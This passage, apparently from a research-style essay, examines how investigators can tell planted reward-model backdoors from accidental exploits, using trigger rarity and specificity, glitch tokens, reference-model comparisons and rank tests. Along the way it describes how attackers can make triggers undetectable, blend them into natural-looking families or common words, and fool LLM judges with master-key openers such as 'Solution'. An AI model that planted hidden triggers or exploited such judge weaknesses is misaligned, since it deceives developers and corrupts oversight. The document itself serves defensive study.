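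The same saturation would occur in a reward model. In the earlier example, a phrase has 100 evenly split clean comparisons. If an attacker adds k comparisons that the phrase always wins, its bonus is log(1 + k/50). The first added comparison raises the bonus by about 0.02 and the 2,000th by only about 0.0005, so a thoroughly planted phrase can look weak by this measure. Khaddaj and colleagues could spot the problem because they knew which images they had poisoned, but an investigator choosing the subset size wouldn't know which comparisons were planted.

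For someone who only wants a safer model, the assumption is reasonable even when it leads the algorithm to the wrong feature. A natural feature stronger than the planted one would make a better trigger, so removing it may be worthwhile anyway. But the algorithm's output is not enough to support an accusation of tampering, because it returns the strongest group of examples in any dataset, including one that nobody touched. It would flag the same 200 tutoring answers whether the weakness was planted or accidental. All eight test datasets contained an attack. Pichler and colleagues criticize the field for this habit, noting that almost all defences lack a reported false positive rate on clean models.

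### When the attacker runs the training

The attackers discussed so far could only alter data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who controls the training, such as a company that a bank hires to build a loan classifier. An honest company would run an algorithm called Train, which returns a model h, but the dishonest company runs one called Backdoor, which returns a model h̃ and a secret key. With the key, the company can reverse the model's decision on any loan application by altering the application slightly.

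The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test A that runs in polynomial time, the difference

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]|

is negligible. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a security parameter, which the attacker can set high enough to put the problem out of reach. So the definition bounds the investigator's computing time but not their ingenuity, and an investigator with unlimited time might still find the backdoor. In the black-box version, the test can only query the model. In the white-box version, it can read all the weights.

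Goldwasser and colleagues achieve the black-box version for any classifier, using digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can feasibly sign a message, but anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The company adds a signature checker to the classifier, which overrides the output whenever one part of the input is a valid signature of another part. Without the secret key, a tester can't feasibly find any input on which the altered model behaves differently from the original. Even a collection of working triggers wouldn't help the tester make a new one. However, someone who reads the weights may notice the checker.

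They achieve the white-box version only for certain networks with one hidden layer and a random first layer. The company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, which conceal a secret vector. Adding this vector to an input reverses the output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can find the tampering, even one with access to the weights and training data. But anyone who sees an input before and after the change can recover the vector by subtracting one from the other.

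The researchers identify four differences between their backdoors and natural adversarial examples, which are small input changes that fool an honestly trained classifier. A backdoored model can look exactly like one trained by a method that guarantees it has no adversarial examples. Anyone might exploit a natural adversarial example, whereas using a backdoor requires the secret key. A backdoor can also be introduced through the random numbers, even when the company proves that it followed the agreed procedure. Finally, a backdoor can work with a much smaller change to the input, about d^ε for an input with d dimensions and a small ε, compared with about √d for natural examples. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 2.5 against 100.

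A secret key is a poor test of whether a weakness was planted. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in one of the white-box constructions, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. Their own backdoor, which works in some deep networks with a fixed random first layer, does give its owner a provable advantage. The backdoored models are statistically so close to honest ones that even a detector with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart. A simple planted trigger such as "SUDO" also works for anyone who learns it, so the absence of a cryptographic key isn't evidence of an accident.

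### How far the two results reach

A malicious annotator has much less power than the loan company. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that data poisoning would not be undetectable in their sense. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related limit for attackers who work only through the labels of poisoned data, and extends it to poisoned preference comparisons. Training that teaches a model to recognize a trigger is itself a way of learning the trigger rule, so a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the rule too.

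Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the sequence, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When it depended on a secret combination of all 16 positions, both attacker and defender stayed at chance. So this kind of poisoner can't use cryptography to hide a working rule. The poisoner can still make the rule resemble honest data, so recovering a rule such as "responses that open with 'Solution:' score highly" doesn't show whether anyone planted it.

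The stronger constructions don't yet cover an ordinary reward model fine-tuned from a pretrained language model. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors can survive further training. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends white-box undetectability to language models, but only to those scrambled by a cryptographic technique that hides how they work.

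An investigator who has a working exploit faces a different problem from one who has only a suspicious model. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a defender who receives a model and one input and must decide whether the input is a trigger. They can guarantee success for some classes of model, but only if the attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. Otherwise, the attacker could start with a model that already had a quirk at the trigger and remove it. The original and altered models would then be interchangeable, and the defender couldn't tell which came first. An attacker who picks "Solution:" as the trigger because it looks natural violates the condition, since that choice isn't random.

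All of these results concern inferences from the data or the model. Provenance records, access logs and knowledge of how the clean data were collected are separate evidence. If R stands for the records, the full likelihood ratio is

[P(D | planted) / P(D | accident)] × [P(R | D, planted) / P(R | D, accident)].

The second factor can be large even when the first is 1. In the tutoring example, the company's original files would show whether the opener was there on delivery, and an access log might show who added it. The company's older work for other clients could show that nobody planted it. Goldwasser and colleagues propose similar remedies for dishonest training, which rely on proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm with random numbers from a trustworthy source. They warn that this is much harder when the client depends on the trainer's expertise as well as its computers.

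A developer doesn't always need to know whether a weakness was planted before repairing the model. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show that for some tasks a developer can remove backdoors without detecting them.

### What each test has to assume

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by their often unstated assumptions and show how each can fail. Doing the same for attribution is useful because a failed assumption there can lead to a false accusation.

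| Test | Assumption it needs | How the assumption can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger is rare or oddly specific | Attackers choose patterns that honest data seldom contain | The attacker uses a hat, or a word like "How" |
| The exploit fails on reference models | Accidental weaknesses recur in independently trained models, and planted ones don't | An unusual base model has its own weakness, or an attacker poisons text that many developers use |
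| Poisoned examples form a separate group in the model's internal features | The attacker did not design the examples to blend in | An attacker who knows the test adapts to it |
| Suspect examples have wrong labels or harm accuracy on clean data | Poisoned examples conflict with honest ones | The attacker leaves correct labels in place, as in the weakest attack of Tong and colleagues |
| Tracing leads to a small group of very influential examples | The planted pattern is stronger than any natural one at the level measured | A natural feature is stronger, or the poisoning is so heavy that single examples no longer matter |
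| The data differ from a trusted clean batch | The batch represents every honest source | The developer had added a new supplier |
| A guarantee shows that no attack below a certain size could have caused the exploit | Useful natural features each appear in more examples than the attacker could alter | Many useful features are rare, so such guarantees cover only small attacks |
| Repeating the logged training run gives the same weights | The logged data and random numbers are themselves honest | The log faithfully reproduces a poisoned dataset or tampered random numbers |
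| Records show who supplied or edited the examples | The attacker could not alter the records, and each account belongs to a known person | Someone used a stolen account |

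## Does a rare or very specific trigger point to planting?

A reward model looks more suspicious if it gives top marks to "cf" than if it gives them to "Solution", because people expect a saboteur to choose a string that hardly anyone writes and that works only when spelled exactly. Being rare and needing an exact spelling are separate properties. The number of prompts an exploit works on and how much it changes the score could also bear on its origin. Each of these four properties needs its own measurement, because an exploit can have any of them without the others.

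### Four measurements

Write r(p, y) for the score of response y to prompt p, and y + s for the same response with the string s added. The effect of the string on that prompt is

e(p, s) = r(p, y + s) − r(p, y).

A master key is the whole response, so the fair comparison is with another response that has no substance, such as a random word. For a judge that writes YES or NO, the effect is the change in how often it writes YES.

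Strength is the average of e(p, s) over many prompts, divided by the standard deviation of the model's scores for ordinary responses. We divide because reward models have no common scale. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten reward models the same one-token answers, and the variance of each model's scores ranged from less than 0.001 to about 12. A one-point rise that is unremarkable in one of these models would therefore be enormous in another.

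Breadth is the share of prompts on which the effect is large enough to matter, for instance by reversing the order of two responses.

Specificity is how quickly the effect weakens as the trigger string changes. The investigator lists variants, such as a changed capital, a missing word or a synonym, before testing any of them, then measures how much of the original effect each one retains.

A trigger's rarity depends on how often the string occurs both in ordinary text and in the preference comparisons. Anyone can estimate its frequency per million words of ordinary text, but counting it in the comparisons requires the training data.

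### What planting and accident predict

A saboteur has two reasons to prefer a rare string. First, the bonus a reward model learns for a pattern depends on what share of the comparisons containing it come from the attacker, and for a code word that share is close to 100%. Second, a rare string is less likely to go off by mistake and expose the attack. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested triggers of one to five words in language models and found that one-word triggers fired on about 1% of ordinary queries and five-word combinations on about 0.1%. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites a theoretical result that also favors rare triggers. An attacker can't avoid losing some accuracy on clean inputs, and the loss grows with the amount of ordinary data near the trigger.

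A planted trigger should be a rare, specific string, at least if the attacker cares mostly about secrecy. It should also have a strong effect on most prompts, since a trigger that rarely works is of little use, although an attacker interested in a single topic would settle for one that works on fewer prompts.

Accidental weaknesses are harder to characterize because they can arise in at least two ways, which predict opposite kinds of trigger. If the exploit comes from a regularity in honest data, the pattern must have occurred in many comparisons, so the trigger should be a common string with related variants that also work. An exploit can also come from a gap in the data, because a few strings that never occurred in training may score highly by chance. These strings would be rare, and they could also be very specific because nothing in the data links their scores to those of similar strings,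 so they would look much like the popular idea of a planted trigger.

The second count for rarity is useful here. Rando and Tramèr's smallest dose of poison was 212 comparisons with "SUDO", a string that otherwise hardly ever ends a request. If a string appears once in 100 million words of ordinary text, one would expect 0.2 occurrences in 20 million words of preference data. If there are 200, somebody or something put them there. An exploit that comes from a gap in the data would have almost none. The 200 might still have an innocent source, such as a supplier's template, but the investigator can now ask about specific examples.

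### Odd high scorers in models that nobody suspects

Christian and colleagues took ten open reward models from a public leaderboard, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and used each one to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" That meant about 128,000 answers for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. The results show which of all possible one-token answers to this question a presumably clean model scores highly.

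Most tokens got low scores, and a small number scored far above the rest. In the smallest model, the top tokens were mostly forms of "love", "wonder", "hope" and "joy". Its ten highest-scoring tokens also included "sonder", which ranked above "wonder". The writer John Koenig coined "sonder" in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own.

A threshold based on a bell curve would raise false alarms on this model, because its token scores have a long upper tail. The scores had a mean of about −5.3 and a standard deviation of about 1.4. "Sonder", which is very rare and looks suspicious by the measurements above, scored 4.2, or 6.8 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores followed a bell curve, the chance that any of 256,000 tokens would score that high would be less than one in half a million. Several forms of "love" scored even higher.

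Christian and colleagues repeated the search for "the best thing ever" and "the worst thing ever", and "sonder" was one of the few tokens that scored highly as an answer to both, along with "depends" and "impossible". Asking opposite questions is an easy way to test how broadly a trigger works, because an answer that scores highly on both is unlikely to do so because it is correct. There is no sign that anyone planted "sonder". It may score highly because the little text in which it appears is mostly admiring.

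Some models' top-ranked choices were also unusual among longer answers. Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" highest in a list of more than 7,000 things, people and concepts, but one ranked "Sports bra" highest and another *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

The researchers also regressed each model's scores on the logarithm of word frequency to check whether the models score common words higher. More frequent words scored significantly higher in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". This is partly because positive words are more common in English. With sentiment held constant, the effect was significant in only two models for "best" and five for "greatest", but in eight for "worst".

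If ordinary training tends to favour common words, something specific must have raised a rare word to the top despite that tendency. A rare high scorer is therefore slightly more surprising than a common one if the weakness is accidental. But the tendency is an average over thousands of words, and in most models it disappears for the "best" prompt once sentiment is held constant. This makes it weak evidence about any single word, particularly one whose meaning might explain its score.

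A string with no meaning deserves more attention. In the same small model, the top tokens were all recognizable words, and in another model from the same developer, most of the lowest-scoring tokens were fragments of program code. If clean models usually give junk low scores, junk at the top is odd. But a determined search can produce it. Christian and colleagues used an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. For "the greatest thing ever" it found "\*\* LIFE.", which scored 9.4 on the small model, against 4.6 for the best single token. For "the worst thing ever" it found a garbled sentence that ends "This famous response WINS!" An investigator comparing the strength of an exploit with that of natural strings should therefore ask how hard someone searched for each.

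### Families of strings

The master keys that Zhao and colleagues tested by hand already included several similar openers. To find more, they collected 1,502,250 short sentences and single words from a simplified Wikipedia, worked solutions to mathematics problems and a dictionary database. They used a small language model to turn each entry into a vector representing its meaning, found the five entries closest to each of three English keys, and picked two from each five at random. All six new strings fooled GPT-4o at least some of the time. The table gives the false positive rates for each original key and new string on two of the five benchmarks.

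| Original key | New string | GSM8K, original → new | Multi-subject RLVR, original → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Solution" | "Solution:" | 40.1% → 36.6% | 22.2% → 23.4% |
| "Solution" | "The solution" | 40.1% → 7.6% | 22.2% → 2.0% |
| "Let's solve this problem step by step." | "Let's do this step by step." | 53.6% → 50.0% | 23.8% → 24.4% |
| "Let's solve this problem step by step." | "Let me solve it step by step." | 53.6% → 42.8% | 23.8% → 18.9% |
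| "Thought process:" | "mental process" | 21.1% → 16.1% | 28.9% → 1.0% |
| "Thought process:" | "Thought experiment" | 21.1% → 4.8% | 28.9% → 4.8% |

These results suggest that natural keys come in families, as expected if the judge responds to anything that sounds like the start of a solution. But small changes in wording weaken the effect by very different amounts. Adding a colon to "Solution" changes little, while adding "The" removes four-fifths of the effect on GSM8K. "Mental process" keeps about three-quarters of the strength of "Thought process:" on GSM8K but almost none of it on Multi-subject RLVR. An investigator who tried only "The solution", or only the second benchmark, could easily conclude that a natural key was very specific. A fair test of specificity needs a good number of variants and several kinds of question.

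Zhao and colleagues didn't report a control group of entries picked at random from the collection, so it isn't clear how much of the effect depends on resemblance to a known key, or how many unrelated strings would also fool GPT-4o.

Planted triggers also belong to families of similar inputs that have the same effect. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tries to reconstruct a trigger from a poisoned model and a small set of clean examples, without the training data. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model to classify film reviews and planted the phrase "Tell me seriously.", which made it call negative reviews positive. They then searched for word combinations with the same effect. When 5% of the positive training reviews contained the phrase, the top three results were "Tell me seriously", "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously". *Defense Against LLM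 Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that, in language models that drop their safety training when a prompt contains a trigger, words other than the planted one also set off the harmful behaviour, and their position in the prompt mattered little. For this reason, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes what it recovers as a "trigger-equivalent token".

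Part of a trigger may have little effect. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) added the same phrase to 0.5% of the negative training reviews and labelled those reviews positive. The full phrase then worked on every negative review in the test set. With "seriously" alone, the model's output still favoured "negative" by an average of about 0.8 on a scale where 1 is certainty. So the trigger seems to keep working when a pronoun is swapped but to nearly stop working when two of its three words are removed.

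The same experiment shows that a planted trigger may not be among the strongest strings. The researchers ranked about 30,000 tokens by how far they pushed negative reviews towards "positive". "Effective" came first, and the planted word "seriously" came 830th, behind hundreds of words that push the verdict for natural reasons. The full phrase didn't rank near the top of the three-word combinations either. In an unpoisoned model, words such as "loves" and "masterpiece" led the list. The planted word rose to second place only after the researchers penalized candidates whose effect inside the model resembled that of ordinary praise. These are classifiers rather than reward models, but a search for a reward model's strongest strings could also turn up many natural candidates.

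Attackers can also adjust how specific a trigger is. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* used training data that included decoys, which are phrases that share some of the trigger's wording but are paired with honest behaviour. The decoys were meant to make the test harder for the detection method, but an attacker could use them to make a trigger more specific. Adding poisoned examples with many variants of the trigger should instead broaden it into a natural-looking family.

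### Natural strings that look like code words

Some tokens are rare and strange even though no attacker was involved. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, gets its vocabulary from one collection of text, and the language model trains on another. If a string was common in the first collection and nearly absent from the second, the model has a token it hardly trained on. People call these "glitch tokens" because they can make a model behave erratically. "SolidGoldMagikarp" is the best-known example.

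Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, searched for under-trained tokens in a range of open models. Such tokens tend to leave signs in the weights; for instance, the vector that represents a token may stay close to zero. They used these signs to pick the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary, then asked the model to repeat each token and counted the token as confirmed under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1%. They also checked the signs on OLMo, whose training data is public, and found that the signs closely tracked how often each token had occurred in training.

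Confirmed tokens typically made up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. Llama 3 8B had 556 out of 128,256, about one in 230. The list for GPT-2 includes pieces of usernames, such as "TheNitrome" and "RandomRedditor", which would look like passwords to most people. GPT-J and Phi-2, which reuse GPT-2's vocabulary but were trained on other data, had considerably more confirmed tokens than GPT-2.

Land and Bartolo tested language models, not reward models, and a reward model won't necessarily score an under-trained token highly. Their counts give the number of tokens whose scores might be erratic, and many of those scores could just as well be low. Still, the counts show that clean models contain many such tokens. These tokens can also be specific to one model. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) found that Llama 2 models of different sizes shared only about a third of their glitch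 tokens, although they use the same tokenizer.

Too much training on a string can also make it stand out. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) reports groups of objectionable tokens in Qwen2.5-1.5B and attributes them to training text that contained those tokens too often. So an investigator who finds a strange string with a clear mark in the weights can't assume that a saboteur planted it.

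### What a search finds by chance

Suppose that in a clean reward model one token in 10,000 has a score high enough to count as anomalous. This rate is invented. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens would then contain about

128,000 × 1/10,000 = 12.8

anomalies, and the probability of finding none would be (1 − 1/10,000)^128,000, or about three in a million. A full search almost always finds an anomalous token whether or not anyone has poisoned the model, so the likelihood ratio for having found one is practically 1.

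Even in a poisoned model, most of the anomalies found would be natural. If one of about 14 anomalous tokens was planted, an anomaly picked at random has about a 7% chance of being the planted one. If only one model in a hundred is poisoned, that chance falls to about 0.07%. It is even lower for longer strings, because there are about 16 billion pairs of tokens, and 1.6 million of them would be anomalous at the same rate.

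The calculation is very different if the investigator had a particular string in mind before testing, perhaps because it appeared in a leaked message or because one contributor used it in hundreds of examples. Such a string has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being anomalous by accident, so if a planted string would nearly always be anomalous, the likelihood ratio is close to 10,000. This holds only if whoever supplied the string did not find it by searching. If an informant tried the whole vocabulary and passed on the best result, the string is no stronger evidence than if the investigator had run the same search.

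Training a policy is also a search. The run that exposed "Thought Process:" used 30,000 questions with four responses to each, so the policy had up to 120,000 chances to find something the judge would accept, about the number of tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary. Many of those responses were alike, and a policy mostly tries things that people write anyway. Still, a policy's discovery of an exploit is only weak evidence of how unusual the exploit is.

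Retesting a candidate trigger on new prompts is good practice, since the top result of a large search often scores well partly by luck. But retesting doesn't show whether the trigger was planted, because a natural anomaly is also a real property of the model and will pass the second test as well as a planted trigger would.

A better remedy is to compare each token with what is normal for it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* compares a suspect model with its base model and ranks every token by how strongly the weight changes act on it. The rankings for two unrelated clean models with the same base had a correlation of 0.78, so most of what stood out had nothing to do with the particular fine-tuning. The method therefore measures how far each token's value lies above its average in a few clean models. With that correction, the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger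 for all 14 ordinary backdoors, all in language models with fewer than half a billion parameters. The method failed when an attacker who knew about it trained the model to keep the statistic low, which did not weaken the backdoor.

### Which combinations carry weight

Rarity, specificity, breadth and strength are each weak evidence of planting on their own. The most telling combination is a string that is rare in ordinary text, frequent in the preference comparisons and strong in its effect on the model, because neither a gap in the data nor a habit common to annotators easily explains all three. An investigator who lacks the comparisons may be able to find similar evidence in the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes an older method that divides the distance fine-tuning moved a word's vector by the logarithm of the word's frequency. Trigger words scored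 about 0.44, and ordinary words less than 0.1. The method works only if fine-tuning changed those vectors.

A meaningless string with a strong, broad and very specific effect is also worth pursuing, unless it came out of a large search. The investigator should first check whether it contains an under-trained token, using the signs that Land and Bartolo used. If it does, accident remains a good explanation.

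Multiplying the likelihood ratios for several properties can overstate the evidence, because the properties overlap. As an invented example, suppose 80% of planted triggers and 20% of accidental exploits are rare, and the same percentages are specific. Each property has a likelihood ratio of 4, and multiplying them gives 16. But under-trained tokens may well be both rare and specific. If 75% of the rare accidental exploits are also specific, compared with 90% of the rare planted triggers, then specificity adds a factor of only 0.90/0.75 = 1.2, and the combined ratio is 4.8.

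An attacker who expects this kind of examination can avoid most of it. The attacker can choose an ordinary word such as "How" as the trigger, so that it isn't rare. The attacker can also limit the trigger's bonus through the labels. If the trigger loses about a third of the comparisons that contain it, the bonus stays at the 0.64 that list formatting received in the earlier calculation. If the attacker edits the weights directly, there are no comparisons to count. The trigger may not even be a string. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes older attacks in which the trigger is a style of writing or a type of sentence structure.

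*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) illustrates how hard such a trigger is to find. The researchers planted a backdoor that responds to prompts written in the voice of someone obsessed with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. They then had the model generate 512 texts without a prompt, hoping it would reproduce some of its poisoned training data. Only one text was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, and it lacked the obsessive tone needed to trigger the backdoor.

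## What does comparison with independently trained reward models show?

An investigator who has a string that earns a high score, such as "Solution", can also test it on other reward models. If most of them score it highly, the cause is probably an accident common to many models. If only the suspect model does, the cause must lie in that model's own history, possibly in tampering. The investigator can't rely on either inference without knowing what the models have in common and how the string was found.

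### Running the test

1. Fix the string, the prompts and, for a judge, the grading instructions before scoring anything on a reference model.
2. Choose control strings that match the exploit in length, position and frequency. For "Solution", these might be other single words that can head a page, such as "Summary" or "Chapter".
3. Score the exploit and the controls on the same prompts with every model.
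4. For each model, subtract the average control score from the average exploit score, then divide by the typical spread of that model's scores for ordinary responses to one prompt.
5. Rank the suspect among the references.

This is a version of the earlier measure of strength, taken against matched controls. For a model M it is

D(M) = [mean r_M(p, s) − mean r_M(p, c)] / sd_M,

where s is the exploit, c runs over the controls and p over the prompts. For a judge, D is simply the difference in how often it writes YES.

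The subtraction in step 4 removes the arbitrary constant that a reward model can add to all its scores for a given prompt, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues point out in *Helping or Herding?* (2023).

The controls matter because some models react to almost any odd string. In *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) scored the safety of five language models' answers before and after adding random strings to the questions. The strings lowered the average score from 2.78 to −0.50 on one model, but only from 2.56 to 2.38 on another. Without controls, an investigator could easily have mistaken an arbitrary string for a trigger on the first model.

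### Four kinds of independence

A reference model can share its base model, preference data, label source or training run (the random seed, example order and settings) with the suspect. References that differ from the suspect in one of these respects at a time are more informative than references that differ in all four. If the exploit fails on a model that differs in all four, any of the differences could be the reason.

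| Reference | If the exploit disappears | If the exploit remains |
|---|---|---|
| Same base model, data and labels, new random seed | It was a quirk of one run, or someone edited the weights afterwards | The original run was not the cause |
| Same data and labels, different base model | The original base model was necessary, perhaps in combination with the data | The original base model was not necessary |
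| Same base model, different data and labels | Something in the suspect's data, labels or run was necessary | The suspect's data were not necessary, and the base model is a likely source |
| Same base model and texts, new annotators | The original labels were necessary | The original labels were not necessary |
| Same pipeline without the suspect examples | Those examples were necessary | Those examples were not necessary |
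| Different in every known respect | Any of the differences could be responsible | The models share a cause, such as a common habit of annotators or an overlap in data that nobody noticed |

Training is partly random, so each row needs several models before an investigator can trust the result.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* shows how such a comparison works, although it tested ordinary words rather than exploits. The researchers trained reward models on two base models, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical settings and one of two non-overlapping collections of preference data. They then compared the reward models' scores for words about achievement, such as "success", and words about relationships, such as "friends". The difference depended mostly on the base model and little on the collection. A trigger planted in the preference data should instead depend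 on the collection, appearing with both base models when they are trained on the poisoned collection and not otherwise.

The researchers also saved each model every 1,000 training steps. The gap between the Llama and Gemma models was widest at the first snapshot, narrowed over the next few, and stayed about the same from roughly a third of the way through training. If exploits behave like these words, an inherited weakness should be present early in preference training and then fade, while one learned from the comparisons should start near zero and grow. A developer who kept snapshots could easily check this, but apparently no one has published such a test on a planted trigger.

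Developers don't always disclose which base model they used. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that uses two models' weights to check whether they descend from the same random starting point. The order of the units inside a network's layers is arbitrary, so separately initialized models would share an order only by chance, while a fine-tuned model keeps its parent's order. The test matches each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and checks whether the matched units are in the same order. Among 210 pairs of open models, it identified all 69 related pairs, including pairs with a model that had been trained on another 750 billion tokens. Someone could defeat this version by shuffling the units. Another version withstands shuffling but lacks the same exact guarantee on the error rate.

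The test does not detect shared data or labels. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent even if they were trained on the same text or one was trained on the other's outputs. The test can still reveal a relationship that isn't clear from the models' names. For example, Zhu and colleagues traced layers of Llama 3.2 3B back to Llama 3.1 8B. Christian and colleagues studied ten leading open reward models, some built on Llama 3.2 3B and some on Llama 3.1 8B, and all ten come from only two families of base model.

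### Retraining without the suspect examples

The most informative reference is a reward model trained with the suspect model's pipeline but without the suspected examples. Rando and Tramèr had such a reference, an unpoisoned model on which "SUDO" had no effect. In a real case, the investigator first has to decide which examples to remove, either by searching for the string or by estimating each example's influence.

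Suppose the investigator suspects 200 comparisons from one contributor. They could train three reward models without these comparisons and three with them, removing 200 other comparisons at random from the second group's data so that all six datasets are the same size. If the suspect comparisons don't affect the exploit, any three of the six models are equally likely to be the three in which it is weakest. There are 20 ways to choose three models from six, so the chance that these are the three trained without the suspect comparisons is 1 in 20. With five models in each group, the chance is 1 in 252.

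Somebody found the exploit by searching the original suspect model, and this design also avoids that problem because nobody searched the six new models. If the exploit doesn't return even with the full data, either the original run was unlucky or someone altered the weights after training.

Removing only part of the poisoned data may change little. In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, even the smallest amount made the model do worse than guessing when the trigger was present. If an investigator removed nine-tenths of an amount ten times as large, the trigger would still work, and the investigator might wrongly conclude that the removed examples were harmless.

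Even a perfect result shows only that the examples caused the exploit. In the earlier tutoring example, removing the 200 answers that start with "Solution:" should remove the exploit whether the tutors wrote that opener or a saboteur added it.

In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li and colleagues object that detectors that rely on clean models defeat their own purpose, since anyone with a clean model for the task could use it instead. This objection is fair if the goal is to get a safe model, but a developer who wants to know whether a contractor tampered with the data has a reason to train clean models even if nobody deploys them.

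### The rank test

An outsider who can't retrain the suspect has to use whatever reference models exist. Suppose there are K of them, all clean. The models are exchangeable if swapping the suspect with any reference would leave the probability of every set of results unchanged, as when the same procedure produced all of them with different random draws. If the suspect is clean too, each of the K + 1 models is equally likely to have the largest D, and the chance that it is the suspect is

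1/(K + 1).

The general formula, which Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) use in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, counts how many references do at least as well as the suspect:

p = (1 + number of references with D at least as large) / (K + 1).

The investigator needs at least 19 reference models to reach the conventional 5% significance level. With nine, the smallest possible p-value is 10%, however far the suspect model is from the references, because the test uses only the models' rank order.

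The 5% is an average over all the reference sets the investigator might have drawn. Bates and colleagues warn that an unlucky set can lead to far more false alarms. If 19 references are independent draws, the probability that the actual false alarm rate exceeds 10% is 0.9^19, or about 14%. To be 95% sure that the rate is no higher than 5%, the investigator would need 59 references.

Exchangeability is the harder requirement to meet. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, the ten highest-scoring tokens for Llama-based reward models included an average of 2.33 words about achievement and independence, such as "Freedom", while those for Gemma-based models included none. If an investigator compared a Llama-based suspect with 19 Gemma-based references, the suspect could easily rank first in its score for "Freedom". The formula would give p = 5%, but the result would reflect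 only the choice of base model. Nineteen references fine-tuned from one base model are also much less varied than one would expect of 19 models.

A low p-value means that a clean model produced in the same way as the references would rarely rank so high, not that the suspect is unlikely to be clean. If a model with a planted trigger always ranked first and a clean model did so 5% of the time, the likelihood ratio would be 20. Under the earlier assumption that one exploit in a hundred is planted, the odds would rise from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of about 17%. Even 17% is too high, because the calculation treats a model with an accidental exploit as a randomly chosen clean model. Investigators examine a model because someone noticed a strong weakness in it, and a strong accidental weakness will often rank first too.

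### Correcting for the search

The calculation so far assumes that the investigator chose the string without looking at the suspect model. But usually somebody found it by trying many strings on that model and keeping the best.

Suppose the suspect and all K references are clean, and each string's effect varies independently from model to model. Someone tries m strings on the suspect and tests only the strongest on the references. The probability that the suspect ranks first is then

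m / (m + K).

Choosing the string that most affects the suspect model biases the comparison, because the reference models are tested only on that string. If a string's effects on different models were independent, a suspect with no planted trigger would show a larger effect than all 19 references 5% of the time when only one string was tried, 34% when the string was the strongest of ten, and 98% when it was the strongest of 1,000. Real strings have partly similar effects on different models, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

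The correction is to run the same search on every reference and compare the best result from each:

B(M) = the largest D that the search finds on M.

The suspect again ranks first by chance with probability 1/(K + 1), because every model was tested equally for weaknesses. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) states the general condition for this result, which is that the scoring method must give the same scores if test items and reference items are swapped.

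Meeting that condition can take a lot of compute. If a policy found the exploit during training, as with "Thought Process:", the investigator has to train a new policy against each reference, with the same starting model, questions and number of attempts. These policies will probably find different strings, but that doesn't matter because the test compares the strength of the best exploits. A full search of the vocabulary takes less compute and is easier to repeat. If a person found the exploit by experimenting for an afternoon, nobody can repeat the search exactly. The investigator can then search the references more thoroughly than the person searched the suspect, which makes a false accusation less likely.

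The correction also makes it much harder for a planted trigger to stand out. The trigger must beat the strongest natural string on every reference, and the planted word "seriously" ranked only 830th in the search described earlier. A suspect that doesn't stand out in the corrected test may still contain a planted trigger.

Selection can also occur among models. An auditor who screens 40 clean models against the same 19 references at the 5% level should expect two to rank first by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard remedy, limits the expected share of false alarms among the models it flags. Bates and colleagues prove that it still does so on average when all the tests share one reference set. But flagging a single model out of 40 at the 5% level requires a p-value of at most 0.00125, and therefore at least 799 references.

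Fisher's combination test, another common method, pools the p-values of all the screened models to test whether any of them is unusual. It assumes that the p-values are independent, but p-values computed from a shared reference set are positively correlated. Bates and colleagues calculate that, with large samples and three times as many test models as reference models, a nominal 5% error rate becomes 20.5%.

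### A competition to find planted triggers

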